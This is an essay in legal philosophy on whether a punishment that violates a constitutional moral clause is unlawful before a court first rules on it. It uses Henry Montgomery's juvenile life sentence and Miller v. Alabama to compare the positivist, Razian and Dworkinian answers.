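# Whether conduct that violates a constitutional moral clause is unlawful before a court says so

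## The question, a worked case and the terms it needs

A moral clause is a constitutional provision that forbids or requires something in moral words. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", the Fourth forbids "unreasonable" searches, and many lawyers read the guarantee of due process as a demand for fairness. Courts work out what such words cover one dispute at a time, so a practice can go on for generations before a court with authority on the point decides whether it violates the clause. In this report, that decision is the "first ruling". Judges and legal philosophers disagree about how the law stood before it. If a court holds a punishment cruel in 2012, was the same punishment already against the law in 1970, or did the court's decision make it so? The answer matters to people sentenced before the ruling and to the officials who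 carried out their sentences. The question is also a test case in a wider dispute over whether moral standards can be part of the law.

### Henry Montgomery's sentence

On 13 November 1963 Henry Montgomery, who had just turned 17, shot and killed Charles Hurt, a sheriff's deputy in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana. According to The Intercept (2015), Hurt was patrolling for truants when he found Montgomery in a field near his school, and Montgomery told police that he panicked. Montgomery was black and Hurt was white. *Justices to consider whether new sentencing decision applies to decades-old murder case* (Howe, 2015) reports that local police jailed more than sixty African-American men during the investigation. A jury convicted Montgomery in 1964, and a death sentence followed automatically. In January 1966 the Louisiana Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *State v. Montgomery* (1966) because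 public prejudice had prevented a fair trial.

The state tried Montgomery again in 1969. The jury could return a verdict of guilty, guilty without capital punishment, manslaughter or not guilty, and it chose the second. That verdict fixed the sentence, so Montgomery had no hearing at which he could offer his age or upbringing as reasons for a lesser one. Experts did testify that he had little foresight, low self-control and an IQ in the 70s. But as his lawyers later explained (Plaisance, Blouin and colleagues, in *Brief for Petitioner*), a jury in the 1960s could use such evidence only to judge his state of mind at the killing. Louisiana courts of the time described the penalty as imprisonment at hard labor for life, while the US Supreme Court describes it as life without parole. The Louisiana Supreme Court affirmed the conviction and sentence in 1970, which ended his ordinary appeals.

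On 25 June 2012 a divided US Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Alabama* that an automatic sentence of life without parole for a murder committed before the age of 18 violates the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The Court reasoned that an automatic sentence makes the offender's youth irrelevant and so carries "too great a risk of disproportionate punishment". A judge who had weighed the offender's youth could still impose life without parole, though the Court expected this to be uncommon. Eighteen days later Montgomery, by then in his sixties and still in prison, filed a motion without a lawyer's help, asking a Louisiana court to correct an illegal sentence.

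The sentence dates from 1969, and the state's courts finished reviewing it in 1970, 42 years before the first ruling. In 1970 no US Supreme Court decision had treated youth as relevant to whether a punishment was cruel. As late as 1989 the Court allowed states to execute people for crimes committed at 16, and it reversed itself only in 2005. Montgomery's lawyers conceded that the distinctive traits of youth "were not incorporated into Eighth Amendment jurisprudence" when his appeals ended.

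"Jurisprudence" here means the body of decided cases, so the lawyers conceded only that courts had not yet recognised anything cruel in such a sentence, not that the sentence wasn't cruel. After 2012 they attacked the same sentence that Louisiana had affirmed in 1970. This clause also has a complication of its own, because US courts read "cruel and unusual" by society's evolving standards of decency. A person might therefore also think that the sentence was lawful in 1970 and became unlawful at some unidentified date before 2012.

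### Four questions that look like one

The question of whether Montgomery's sentence was "legal" in 1970 could mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One question is whether the sentence was unlawful, meaning contrary to a legal duty, in this case the state's duty not to inflict cruel and unusual punishments. A legal duty can exist without a penalty for breaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives the example of the duty of courts to apply the law, which exists without any provision for punishing a court that fails to do so.

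Validity, by contrast, is a property of statutes and orders. A statute is valid if it exists as law in the legal system and has legal effect; the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen called validity a norm's specific mode of existence. Louisiana had a murder statute and a rule about verdicts, and the trial judge who followed them did what state law required. Ordinary legal vocabulary blurs the distinction between validity and lawfulness. Louisiana courts mostly use "illegal sentence" to mean one that the sentencing statute does not authorise, and by that measure Montgomery received the only legal sentence available. But they will also hear a motion to correct an illegal sentence when a prisoner relies on a US Supreme Court decision that bars the punishment for a whole class of offenders, as Montgomery did.

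Liability is the question of whether anyone must pay damages or face punishment for what happened. One can coherently think that the sentence was unlawful and that the warden, who held Montgomery in good faith and under a court's order, owes him nothing. US law includes a similar idea in qualified immunity, the rule that officials pay no damages unless the right they violated was clearly established when they acted.

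The last term is remedy, which means what the wronged person gets. Montgomery asked for a new sentencing hearing at which a court could make him eligible for parole. The Louisiana courts refused because, in their view, *Miller* did not apply to cases whose appeals had already ended. Strictly, that refusal concerned only remedy. A court can refuse to reopen an old sentence for the sake of finality without finding that the sentence was lawful when a judge imposed it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour in *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), quoting an 1880 decision in which the justices had already distinguished lawfulness from remedy. They wrote that a conviction under an unconstitutional statute is "illegal and void", even if the judgment is final in the sense that "there may be no means of reversing it".

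Much conduct that violates a moral clause is not based on any statute. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that conditions at Angola, Louisiana's state penitentiary, violated the Eighth Amendment. The court cited rapes and stabbings among the inmates, overcrowding and safety hazards. There was no enactment whose validity anyone could dispute, but a prisoner hurt there in 1975 could still ask whether the state was breaking the law that year, whether some official was liable and whether a court would do anything for him. A theory that explains the years before a first ruling only by the status of the statute therefore covers Montgomery's case but not the Angola inmates'.

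### Positivism, recognition and sources

Most of the philosophical literature on these questions starts from legal positivism, the thesis that what the law is depends on social facts and not on whether the law is good. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Positivists claim that the injustice of a rule is never enough by itself to show that the rule is not law. They do not claim that people ought to obey whatever the law happens to be, or that judges should keep morality out of their decisions. For a positivist, a person who proved in 1970 that Montgomery's sentence was cruel would also have needed a social fact connecting cruelty with illegality to show that the sentence was unlawful. The Eighth Amendment looks very much like such a fact, which is why moral clauses make a hard case for positivists.

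The most influential account of which social facts determine the law is that of the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992). Hart argued that in every legal system officials share a practice of treating certain things as law, which he called the rule of recognition. The rule need not be enacted. It exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise colleagues who depart from it, and ordinary citizens may not know what it contains. Hart's simplest example was the British rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. The American rule is more complicated, since officials there rank the Constitution above statutes and treat the Supreme Court's reading of it as binding. The puzzle about Montgomery then depends on whether American officials treat as unlawful every punishment that is cruel and unusual, or only those that a court has held to be so. The answer doesn't matter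 for everyday purposes, but it determines whether such a punishment was unlawful in the years before a court first ruled on it.

In this literature, a source is a social fact that makes law, such as an enactment, a judicial decision or a custom. Anyone can establish that a source exists without taking a moral position. In 1970 the sources bearing on Montgomery included the text of the Eighth Amendment, the Louisiana murder statute and the state courts' judgments in his own case, and none of them directly addressed whether an automatic life sentence is cruel when the offender was 17. *Miller* added a source that did. Such decisions also change the legal meaning of moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once a court has held that some remedy is not "just", its holding helps fix the legal meaning of "just", which can drift away from the ordinary meaning over time. Positivists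 can therefore agree that the 2012 ruling changed something, but they disagree about what legal effect the word "cruel" had on its own before then.

Inclusive positivists think the word "cruel" could already have made a sentence unlawful before a court said so. Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, defines their view as the claim that a norm's legal validity can, but need not, depend on its consistency with moral principles. Morality affects validity only where a legal system's officials have made it do so, by adopting a text like the Eighth Amendment or by settled habit. Hart accepted this view in the postscript to *The Concept of Law* and gave the United States as an example. Because inclusive positivism is only a claim about what is possible, it doesn't settle whether Montgomery's sentence was unlawful in 1970. That conclusion also requires that American practice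 uses cruelty itself as a test and that the sentence was cruel.

Exclusive positivists deny this possibility. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), the best known of them, held that the sources always suffice to identify the law, without moral argument. Exclusive positivists take a moral clause to be an instruction to judges to reason morally when the sources don't settle a question, and they hold that judges who do so make new law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* quotes Raz as saying that a question the sources leave open "lacks a legal answer", and the law on it is unsettled. Philosophers usually argue about the validity of rules, but the same disagreement arises over whether cruelty can make an act unlawful, with or without a statute.

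### Three answers for 1970

Applied to Montgomery, the rival positions come out like this:

- The sentence was already unlawful, because the Constitution forbade cruel punishments in 1970 and this was one, whether or not any court had noticed.
- The law was unsettled, because no source in 1970 determined whether such a sentence was cruel, and there was no legal answer until the Supreme Court supplied one in 2012.
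- The sentence rested on a valid statute, which bound the trial judge and would go on having legal effect until a court struck it down.

Inclusive positivists can defend the claim that the sentence was already unlawful, and so can followers of Ronald Dworkin, positivism's most influential critic. Dworkin's interpretivism holds that the law is whatever follows from the morally best reading of past legal practice. Exclusive positivists hold that the law was unsettled. The Oxford legal philosopher Thomas Adams has recently defended the claim about the statute in *Criteria of Validity*. He thinks both positivist camps have misdescribed what constitutional limits do. A Jotwell review of the article summarizes his view that a statute breaching such a limit "exists as valid law until a court declares otherwise".

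The claim that the sentence was already unlawful contradicts the claim that the law was unsettled. Adams's position conflicts less sharply with either claim, because it is about validity. One could consistently believe that Louisiana's statute was valid law in 1970 and that the state broke a constitutional duty by sentencing Montgomery under it.

Several kinds of evidence could bear on the choice among the three answers. Philosophers offer arguments, many of them about what law is for and whether it could serve that purpose if people had to reason morally to find out what it required. A constitution may specify what happens to acts that officials performed under a law before a court struck it down. Judicial practice is also evidence, and on Hart's account it is strong evidence, because the rule of recognition simply is what officials do. In Montgomery's case, for example, the Louisiana Supreme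 Court threw out his first conviction in 1966 and wrote that nobody could reasonably say the verdict and sentence had been "lawfully obtained". This most naturally means that the trial was unlawful when it took place, two years before the ruling. It is weak evidence, though, because the right to a fair trial was not new in 1966 and the judges were not ruling on it for the first time. Finally, surveys can show what lawyers and lay people believe about whether an immoral rule can be law, and whether their beliefs fit any of the three answers.

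## The argument that the punishment was already unlawful

An inclusive positivist can argue that Montgomery's sentence was unlawful from the day the judge imposed it. The argument takes five steps:

1. American officials share a practice of treating the Constitution as supreme law, so a state acts unlawfully when it does what the Constitution forbids.
2. The Constitution forbids states to inflict cruel and unusual punishments.
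3. The ban covers punishments that really are cruel and unusual, whether or not a court has said so yet.
4. An automatic sentence of life without parole for a killing at 17 is cruel and unusual, and it already was in 1969.
5. Louisiana therefore acted unlawfully when it sentenced Montgomery, and the US Supreme Court found this out in 2012.

Few American lawyers would dispute that the Constitution is supreme or that it contains the ban, and the Supreme Court had applied the ban to the states in 1962, seven years before Montgomery's second trial. The argument therefore depends on the claims that the clause refers to cruelty itself and that this sentence was cruel. The word "unusual" is also a problem for the argument. When the Court decided *Miller*, 28 states and the federal government still had automatic sentences of this kind for some juveniles tried as adults, and the majority had to explain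 why the practice was unconstitutional even though so many jurisdictions used it.

### Where positivists find room for cruelty

In a 1967 essay, Dworkin described positivism as the view that officials identify law by its pedigree, meaning how a rule came into being, and never by its content. On that description, no positivist could accept cruelty as a legal test. Hart denied in his posthumous postscript that he had ever held this view. He wrote that in some systems the ultimate criteria of validity "might explicitly incorporate besides pedigree, principles of justice or substantive moral values". Adams points out that Hart's 1961 book had already left room for this.

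Not all of Hart's examples help this argument. Carey, in *What Is the Rule of Recognition in the United States?*, quotes a passage of the postscript that offers the Sixteenth and Nineteenth Amendments as limits on the content of legislation. The Sixteenth allows a federal income tax, and the Nineteenth forbids denying anyone the vote because of sex. An official can see that a statute keeps women from voting without judging whether it should, so these amendments show only that a test for law can depend on content, whereas applying a ban on cruelty also requires a moral judgment.

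Hart declined to commit legal theory to any view on whether moral judgments can be objectively true. He accepted that if they cannot, a moral clause only directs judges to make law according to their best moral judgment. In that case, the Supreme Court had no fact to discover about whether Montgomery's sentence was cruel. The claim that the sentence "already was" cruel in 1969 therefore depends on the view that moral judgments can be objectively true, which Hart refused to take.

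Ehrenberg's *Inclusive Legal Positivism and the Fallibility of Officials* raises a related difficulty for inclusive positivists, who hold that law is a social fact but let its validity depend on morality, which isn't one. They can answer that only the officials' acceptance of the moral test has to be a social fact. A theme park's rule that riders must be 1.4 metres tall exists because the staff enforce it, but nobody's height depends on the staff. This seems a good answer as long as cruelty, like height, is a fact that doesn't depend on officials.

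Even if morality can be a test for law, someone has to show that American officials use it as one. Waluchow argues that inclusive positivism matches how many legal systems are understood in their own norms and practices. But exclusive positivists accept that judges reason morally under constitutional moral clauses, and they count the result as new law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, moral language in a judgment doesn't establish that morality is a test for law.

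Montgomery's case needs a factual claim about what officials do, and of three philosophers who developed inclusive positivism, only Waluchow rests his view on such a claim. According to Himma (2005), in *Final Authority to Bind with Moral Mistakes*, Waluchow holds the view largely because he thinks it describes more accurately how Canadian judges decide cases, and his main evidence comes from Canada. Coleman (1998), in *Incorporationism, Conventionality, and the Practical Difference Thesis*, wanted to combine a convention among officials with an account of legal reasoning close to Dworkin's. He later denied that descriptions of practice could decide between inclusive and exclusive positivism. Matthew Kramer, a Cambridge legal philosopher, told Himma that he was neutral about actual practice and that only empirical studies could assess it.

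### Morality as a limit, and morality as enough by itself

Inclusive positivists also disagree about how far morality can determine the law. In Waluchow's version, moral standards limit law made in the ordinary way. A statute may pass both houses of a legislature and still be invalid because it breaches a standard of justice that officials accept as a test of validity. Coleman and Kramer go further and allow that a norm nobody enacted can be law simply because it is morally correct, if officials' practice gives moral correctness that role. Adams rejects both versions but considers Waluchow's more plausible.

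The stronger version arose as an answer to one of Dworkin's favourite examples, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which New York's highest court refused to let a murderer inherit under his victim's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, and the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Carey explains that if moral correctness can be enough to make a norm law, that principle could be law without passing any test of pedigree. Bustamante, de Matos and Coelho, in *Law, Morality and Judicial Reasoning*, report that Kramer accepts that a legal system could logically have moral correctness as its only test for law, but calls such a system "unsustainable as a matter of credible possibility".

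Waluchow's version is enough for Montgomery's case. The Eighth Amendment is enacted law, and its words limit what a state may do under its murder statute. Its ban on cruel and unusual punishments also applied directly to the conditions at Angola.

The argument doesn't require a specific rule against automatic life without parole for juveniles. A general ban on cruel punishments can make a particular sentence unlawful, just as a general duty to drive with care makes a particular act of overtaking unlawful even though no statute mentions it. An inclusive positivist who claims that American law in 1969 already contained the specific rule needs more support, because nobody had enacted or announced it. It could have been law only because it followed from a moral truth, which brings the claim close to Coleman's and Kramer's version.

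### When the sentence became unlawful

Whether and when the sentence was unlawful depends on what "cruel" refers to. If it refers to moral truth, the sentence was unlawful when the judge imposed it. The Court reasoned in 2012 that adolescents are less responsible for what they do and more able to change, and this was just as true in 1969. But this reading also awkwardly implies that if the majority in *Miller* misjudged the morality, the sentence was never cruel and Louisiana never broke the law, even though every American court must now proceed as if it had. Himma argues from such cases that a test is not really a moral test if a court's wrong answer to it is binding.

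In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), Waluchow argued instead that judges applying a moral clause should look to the "community's constitutional morality", the moral commitments a community has taken on through its constitutional law and practice. These may differ from current popular opinion. A community can fail to notice what its commitments require, so on this reading too a punishment can be unlawful before anyone says so. But it is harder to say when the punishment became unlawful. Americans had run separate courts for juveniles since 1899, which suggests a commitment to treating the young as less to blame. Yet they allowed executions for crimes committed at 16 or 17 until 2005. An honest interpreter of American commitments in 1969 could conclude that they already ruled out Montgomery's sentence, or that they came to do so only decades later.

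A court can also take a moral word to refer to what people actually think. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Supreme Court of Canada, which treats a publication as criminally obscene only if it is "harmful", and takes "harmful" to mean what the community regards as degrading or intolerable. If "cruel" works like this, the dispute among positivists hardly matters to the case. Even an exclusive positivist can say that a punishment was unlawful before the first ruling, because opinion is a social fact that a historian can establish without taking a moral position. But it would be difficult to show that American opinion in 1969 condemned Montgomery's sentence. On this reading the sentence probably became unlawful only while Montgomery was serving it.

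The five-step argument therefore supports 1969 as the date only if "cruel" refers to moral truth or the country's commitments already went further than its practice.

### Where morality gives no single answer

Kramer accepts that some moral questions have no uniquely correct answer, so the argument is limited even for an inclusive positivist. If it is neither true nor false that a punishment is cruel, the clause and morality do not settle whether it is lawful. A court that has to decide must choose, and its choice makes law. In such cases, Kramer would agree with exclusive positivists that the punishment is not unlawful until the court rules that it is.

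Hart had made a similar point in 1961 about a legislature that requires an industry to charge only a "fair rate" and leaves a regulator to work out what that is. Some rates are plainly extortionate and others plainly too low to keep the industry going. For rates between these extremes, Hart denied that there was "one uniquely correct answer to be found" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) and thought that the regulator could only reach a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. "Fair" and "cruel" are both moral words. Coleman admits that such words give judges more law to apply, which reduces their discretion, but are also vague, which increases it.

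*Miller* probably contains both kinds of question. Montgomery had only just turned 17, and one can believe that it is plainly cruel to ignore the youth of a boy that age. But the Court drew its line at the eighteenth birthday, and it is very hard to believe that morality draws it exactly there. When the Court chose the same age for the death penalty in 2005, it acknowledged that the traits that distinguish the young do not disappear at 18. The Court therefore almost certainly made the law for a killer one day short of 18, though for a 14-year-old it may have recognised that the punishment was already cruel. Inclusive positivists can thus give different answers for different prisoners who benefit from the same ruling.

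### Dworkin's route through past practice

Dworkin concluded that the punishment was already unlawful without relying on Hart's rule of recognition. As Carey describes his method, a judge collects the statutes, precedents and principles that bear on a case and looks for the reading that best fits and morally justifies them. The judge must follow that reading even if other officials would reject it. According to Green's *Expanding Law's Empire*, the underlying thesis is that moral principles are among the "grounds" of law, so the truth of statements about the law depends partly on morality.

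Applying the method to Montgomery means finding the best reading of American legal practice as it stood in 1969. The Supreme Court had struck down a punishment as out of proportion to the offence in 1910, four justices had tied the Eighth Amendment to evolving standards of decency in 1958, and states had treated young offenders separately for seventy years. If the principle that best fits and justifies this practice is that punishment must reflect how far an offender is to blame, then automatic life without parole for a boy of 17 was unlawful in 1969, and the judges who affirmed it made a legal mistake.

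Dworkin's reasoning differs somewhat from the inclusive positivist's. He didn't need officials to have agreed on cruelty as a test, and on his view a cruel punishment isn't necessarily unlawful, because a reading that condemned it might fit the rest of the law too badly. The requirement of fit also makes it less certain than it first appears that the sentence was already unlawful in 1969. The majority in *Miller* relied heavily on decisions from 2005 and 2010 that limited the punishment of juveniles, and these weren't yet part of legal practice. A follower of Dworkin who thinks the sentence was unlawful in 1969 has to make the case from the older legal materials alone.

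Dworkin was also much less willing than Hart or Kramer to admit that a question might have no answer. In *No Right Answer* (1978) he imagined a statute that made "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and two men, Tom and Tim, who signed a contract on a Sunday. The community is deeply divided over whether this makes the contract sacrilegious. Dworkin defended what he called an "unpopular view", that a judge could still look for the right answer. He thought that a vague word does not make the law vague, because there are principles about how to read vague statutes, and these can favour one side. He added elsewhere that a judge who makes new law in such a case applies it unfairly to people who acted before it existed. Hart's regulator and Dworkin's judge both face a vague moral word, and the difference between them is whether legal principles really run out. Dworkin's examples make it plausible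 that they run out less often than Hart supposed, but don't show that they never do.

### Can officials share a test they disagree about?

Dworkin also tried to show that inclusive positivism was incoherent. Hart's rule of recognition has to be a shared practice, but judges who apply moral tests constantly disagree about the results. Dworkin concluded that a rule making morality a test of law cannot be a shared practice, so something other than convention must bind judges to apply moral standards.

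Coleman replied that people can disagree about which rule to follow, or agree on the rule and disagree about what it requires. If judges all accept that cruel punishments are unlawful but disagree about whether a particular sentence is cruel, they still share a rule. Dworkin called the distinction "doubtful" and objected that one can describe any disagreement either way. Coleman answered that because Dworkin was claiming a contradiction, a positivist had only to show that one sensible description avoids it. Coleman seems to be right on that point, since members of a chess club can argue over which game was the most beautiful while sharing a rule that the most beautiful game wins the prize.

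Coleman's reply supports Montgomery less than it supports positivism in general. He accepted that some constitutional disagreements are about the content of the rule of recognition rather than its application. He thought this was true of the dispute behind *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court asserted its power to refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes. He also thought that some disputes of this kind are best understood as disputes over how to extend the law.

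Part of the disagreement in *Miller* looks similar. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the majority's test itself, on the ground that the founders meant the clause to forbid torturous methods of punishment, not disproportionate sentences. Kramer argues in *In Defense of Hart* that officials can share a rule of recognition while disagreeing about some of its elements, and this explains how American law survives such disputes. But their practice doesn't settle the elements they disagree about. If judges in 1969 had no common view on whether the clause covered disproportionate prison terms, then by Coleman's own account the majority in 2012 extended the law, and the claim that the clause refers to cruelty in every form goes beyond what officials had agreed.

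An inclusive positivist can fall back on a more limited agreement, since nearly all American officials accept that the Eighth Amendment is law, whatever it turns out to mean. But that agreement does not include a theory of what the words mean, which the argument needs before it can reach any conclusion about Montgomery.

### An illegality that nobody can prove

Conduct can be unlawful even when nobody can show that it is. Undiscovered crimes, for example, are still illegal. Himma observes that citizens' frequent failure to meet their duties under the criminal law doesn't cancel those duties, and Kramer defends Hart's view that a law can remain valid even when people widely break it without being punished, unless the system has a rule that long disuse ends a law. So the fact that no lawyer in 1970 could have proved to a court's satisfaction that Montgomery's sentence was cruel doesn't by itself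 show that the sentence was lawful.

Still, Montgomery's case differs from an undetected crime. When a poisoner escapes suspicion, the poisoning is hidden, but its illegality would be obvious if it came out. In 1970 everyone could see what Louisiana had done to Montgomery, and only its legality was in doubt. A debt that nobody has calculated is a closer comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical tax statute that charges 8 per cent a year on overdue accounts. A taxpayer who pays late owes a definite sum, including compound interest, before anyone has calculated it, although no statute or judgment states the figure. So a legal result can be definite but unknown even when all the facts are known.

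But everyone accepts the same method for calculating interest, and there is no such method for cruelty. This is the serious part of the objection, and Dworkin responded by attacking the assumption behind it, that a statement cannot be true unless someone could demonstrate it once all the ordinary facts were known. That assumption would rule out much more than illegality before a court ruling. Anyone who believes that slavery was wrong in 1700, when no argument would have convinced most European governments, already accepts that a moral claim can be true before people can prove it to one another. Someone who doubts that moral claims are ever true can keep the objection, but must then accept, as Hart pointed out, that moral clauses only tell judges to use their own best judgment.

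A person might accept all this about morality and still think that law is different because people have to be able to use it. In Carey's account, inclusive positivists answer that the rule of recognition determines what makes a norm valid and need not provide a way to find out which norms are valid. That position is coherent, though it offers little help to a judge in Baton Rouge in 1969. Coleman once read Raz as arguing that law can have authority only if ordinary citizens can identify it without controversy, but in 1998 he withdrew that reading as a misunderstanding. Raz's own argument would apply even if it were obvious to everyone whether a punishment is cruel.

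## The argument that the first ruling makes the law

Raz argued that because officials who govern by law claim a right to obedience, law must at least be the kind of thing that could have authority. He used an arbitrator as his model of authority. Suppose two neighbours who cannot agree on who should pay for a fence ask a third person to decide. The arbitrator weighs the reasons on each side, and the neighbours then follow the decision instead of weighing those reasons themselves. This helps them only if they can find out what the arbitrator decided without first working out who ought to pay. A ruling that "whoever ought to pay shall pay" would not settle their dispute. Raz concluded that people must be able to identify a law without answering the moral question it exists to settle, whether that question is hard or easy.

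For an exclusive positivist, the law on Montgomery's sentence was therefore unsettled in 1970, since nobody could tell from the sources alone whether the sentence was cruel. Raz thought that gaps in the law arise when lawmakers address a subject in words that leave the answer open, such as "cruel." By contrast, he thought that conduct is usually permitted when no source addresses the subject at all.

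Raz called judges' power to settle such a question a directed power. The exclusive positivist Andrei Marmor explains in *Constitutional Interpretation* that judges have a duty to use this power and may use it only for certain reasons. By contrast, someone with an ordinary legal power, such as the power to make a will, may choose never to use it. As an example of the limit on reasons, a judge can't strike down a punishment because it costs too much, since expense has nothing to do with cruelty. Marmor adds that judges should generally rely on sound moral reasoning and not on widely shared values, which he thinks hardly need constitutional protection.

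The judges' answer then becomes law. Marmor argues that any interpretation adds something that a reader could not get just by understanding the words. A critic's interpretation of a novel does not change the novel, but a court's interpretation is binding, so it changes the law "from the point of interpretation onwards". A later court can preserve the law by following earlier rulings, but Marmor thinks that a court with no earlier ruling to follow has nothing to preserve, so on his account a first ruling always makes new law.

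On this view, the court also applies its new law to the past, as when the US Supreme Court made a rule in *Miller* in 2012 and immediately applied it to sentences that trial judges had imposed under the old law. The two prisoners in the case had both taken part in killings at 14, years before the decision.

This doesn't mean that the Constitution authorised Montgomery's sentence in 1970. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2007) points out in *Adjudication and the Law* that a court can have the power to create a right for someone who doesn't yet have one. A Louisiana court could have ruled in Montgomery's favour in 1970 without defying any law, and on Raz's view he was entitled to ask it to. Reading judgments closely can't settle the matter because, as Endicott observes, judges who write "we hold that the defendant is liable" typically don't specify whether they are enforcing an old liability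 or imposing a new one, and may not have either in mind.

### Raz's "Incorporation by Law"

Raz returned to moral clauses in a 2004 article, "Incorporation by Law". He argued that morality already applies to judges, legislators and prison wardens because they are people, so cruelty matters even without a constitutional clause. Inclusive positivists, by contrast, hold that morality is outside the law until lawmakers bring it in. For Raz, the question was how cruelty could ever stop mattering in a courtroom. He answered that lawmakers can exclude moral considerations by settling a matter in advance, as Louisiana did when it made Montgomery's sentence automatic.

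A moral clause limits lawmakers' power to exclude moral considerations from judges' decisions. On Raz's reading, the Eighth Amendment prevents legislators from making cruelty irrelevant, so a judge may still take cruelty into account where a statute would otherwise rule it out. The amendment does not turn morality into American law. Raz compared moral clauses with the rules that tell a court to apply foreign law to some disputes. An English judge may have to decide a contract case by French law, but French law does not become part of English law as a result.

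A warden in 1970 might keep a man in a bare isolation cell for months, as the prison's regulations allow, when no court has ruled on the practice. If the clause prevents the regulations from excluding cruelty as a consideration, the warden still has a moral duty not to be cruel. Whether he also has a legal duty to weigh cruelty depends on whom the clause addresses, which its text does not specify. Lutz (2018) describes the clause as a limit on the state's power to impose sanctions, and a warden exercises that power every day.

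John Gardner (2010), an Oxford legal philosopher and exclusive positivist, gave a narrower reading in *Justification under Authority*. He took a moral clause to be a condensed instruction to some official to decide whether the relevant immorality is present. "Cruel punishments, in other words, do not per se violate the Eighth Amendment," he wrote. A punishment violates it only if an official with the necessary authority has found the punishment cruel. If that official is a judge, a warden has a moral duty but no legal duty concerning cruelty before the ruling.

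If the clause does address the warden, an exclusive positivist might say that it requires him only to consider whether the isolation is cruel. An observer could tell, without making any moral judgment, whether he had done so. A warden who never considered the question would then have acted unlawfully in 1970, even on Raz's view, while one who considered it and reached the wrong answer would not.

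But it is hard to see why judges' legal duty would be only to think about cruelty. Marmor says that the clause justifies striking down only penal practices "which are really cruel". If judges have a legal duty to apply that standard, then whether they have fulfilled it depends on a moral question. Suppose that Montgomery's lawyers had correctly argued in 1970 that his sentence was cruel, and that the Louisiana Supreme Court had rejected the argument. The court would have breached its legal duty that day, even without a later ruling. And if judges can breach a legal duty by misjudging what is cruel, there is no obvious reason why wardens can't.

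Raz's comparison with foreign law supports the same conclusion. An English judge who misreads French law in a case that French law governs makes an error under English law, even though French law is not part of English law. Similarly, an act can be unlawful because it is cruel even if morality is not part of the law. Raz could answer that a conclusion drawn from a law and a moral truth together is not law, and he did reject the view that everything that follows from the law in this way is law. That answer shows that American law in 1970 contained no rule against sentences like Montgomery's, but not that Louisiana complied with the rule that American law did contain. To show that Louisiana complied, an exclusive positivist needs Gardner's claim that the clause addresses only those who have authority to settle what is cruel, and "Incorporation by Law" doesn't establish it.

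### The rack, the life sentence and an untried punishment

Exclusive positivists can call some acts unlawful before a court rules on them. Much of what happens in a cruel prison is unlawful whatever the Eighth Amendment means. A guard who beats an inmate, for example, commits a crime. Marmor also insists that constitutional law has easy cases. Governments run elections and appoint officials under provisions they can apply without interpretation. And previous decisions are sources of law, so a ruling on one punishment can make others unlawful before any court considers them.

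If a state had put a prisoner on the rack in 1970, this would have been unlawful under any theory. In *Wilkerson v. Utah* (1878), the Supreme Court allowed an execution by shooting but gave examples of torture that the Eighth Amendment forbids, including disembowelling and burning alive. Lawyers could tell from these examples that the rack was also forbidden, without a court having to name it.

It is less clear what exclusive positivists can say about a federal official who used the rack in 1850, before any such decision. Adams argues that on their view the Constitution did not prohibit any punishment, "however barbaric or unfair", until a court ruled that it did. This seems too strong, because custom is also a source of law. Lutz reports that the framers took the clause's words from the English Bill of Rights and apparently understood them to forbid "barbarous" punishments. If American officials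 in 1850 all treated torture as forbidden, an exclusive positivist can cite that practice to say that the rack was already unlawful. But this explanation is awkward. The rack would be unlawful because officials agreed that it was forbidden, and its cruelty would matter only as the cause of their agreement.

Endicott has tried elsewhere to save Raz's theory by confining its surprising results to cases where the moral word is indeterminate, so that "cruel" would cover the rack even without a court ruling or a custom. The compromise is attractive but fits poorly with Raz's argument from authority, under which identifying the law can't depend on moral reasoning, even when the moral question is easy.

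Neither precedent nor custom helped Montgomery challenge his sentence. The Court had condemned a disproportionate punishment in 1910, but a judge applying that decision to a boy of 17 would have had to evaluate his blame. Custom favoured the state, since officials in many places imposed severe adult sentences on offenders of his age. An exclusive positivist could even say that the sentence was lawful in 1970 because officials agreed in treating such sentences as permitted. But common practice does not show that officials had considered whether the clause allowed these sentences, so "unsettled" is the more cautious description.

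Suppose a state develops a drug that permanently erases a prisoner's memories of his children, and the legislature makes it a punishment for fraud. The drug causes no pain. No court has ruled on anything like it, and no custom has had time to form. Almost everyone would immediately call the punishment cruel. An inclusive positivist can say that it is unlawful from its first use, while an exclusive positivist has to say that its constitutionality is unsettled until a court rules. Judges could reason by analogy from the decisions about torture, but they would need to make a moral judgment to decide that the analogy holds.

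A prisoner facing the drug could go to court first, and on Raz's view the judges would have a legal duty to rule as morality requires. The two theories give different answers only if the state acts before he gets to court. Then an exclusive positivist must say that the state did something monstrous that the Constitution had not yet forbidden. This counts against the view more heavily than Montgomery's case does, because lawyers in 1970 could reasonably disagree about whether his sentence was cruel.

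### Whether the loser suffers for a new duty

Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that if judges make law and apply it to past events, the losing party is held to a duty that the judge created after the party acted. He thought this was unfair, and took it as a reason for judges in hard cases to look for rights and duties that the parties already have.

Hart replied in his postscript that retroactive law is unjust when it disappoints people who relied on the law as it stood. In a hard case, he argued, the law is incomplete, so nobody has a clear rule to rely on and there is no justified expectation to disappoint. Dworkin's own theory gives the loser no better warning. A company that loses a lawsuit over a duty that existed all along, but that nobody could confidently identify before the judgment, is as surprised as one that loses over a new duty.

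Dworkin later developed the objection through an imaginary case. Mrs Sorenson took a harmful generic drug that eleven manufacturers had carelessly sold, and she can't prove whose pills she took. Her lawyers want each company to pay according to its share of the market, a remedy no court has ever ordered. Dworkin argued that on Hart's theory the law must be against her, so judges could help her only by ignoring legality, the principle that the state may use force only under standards already in place.

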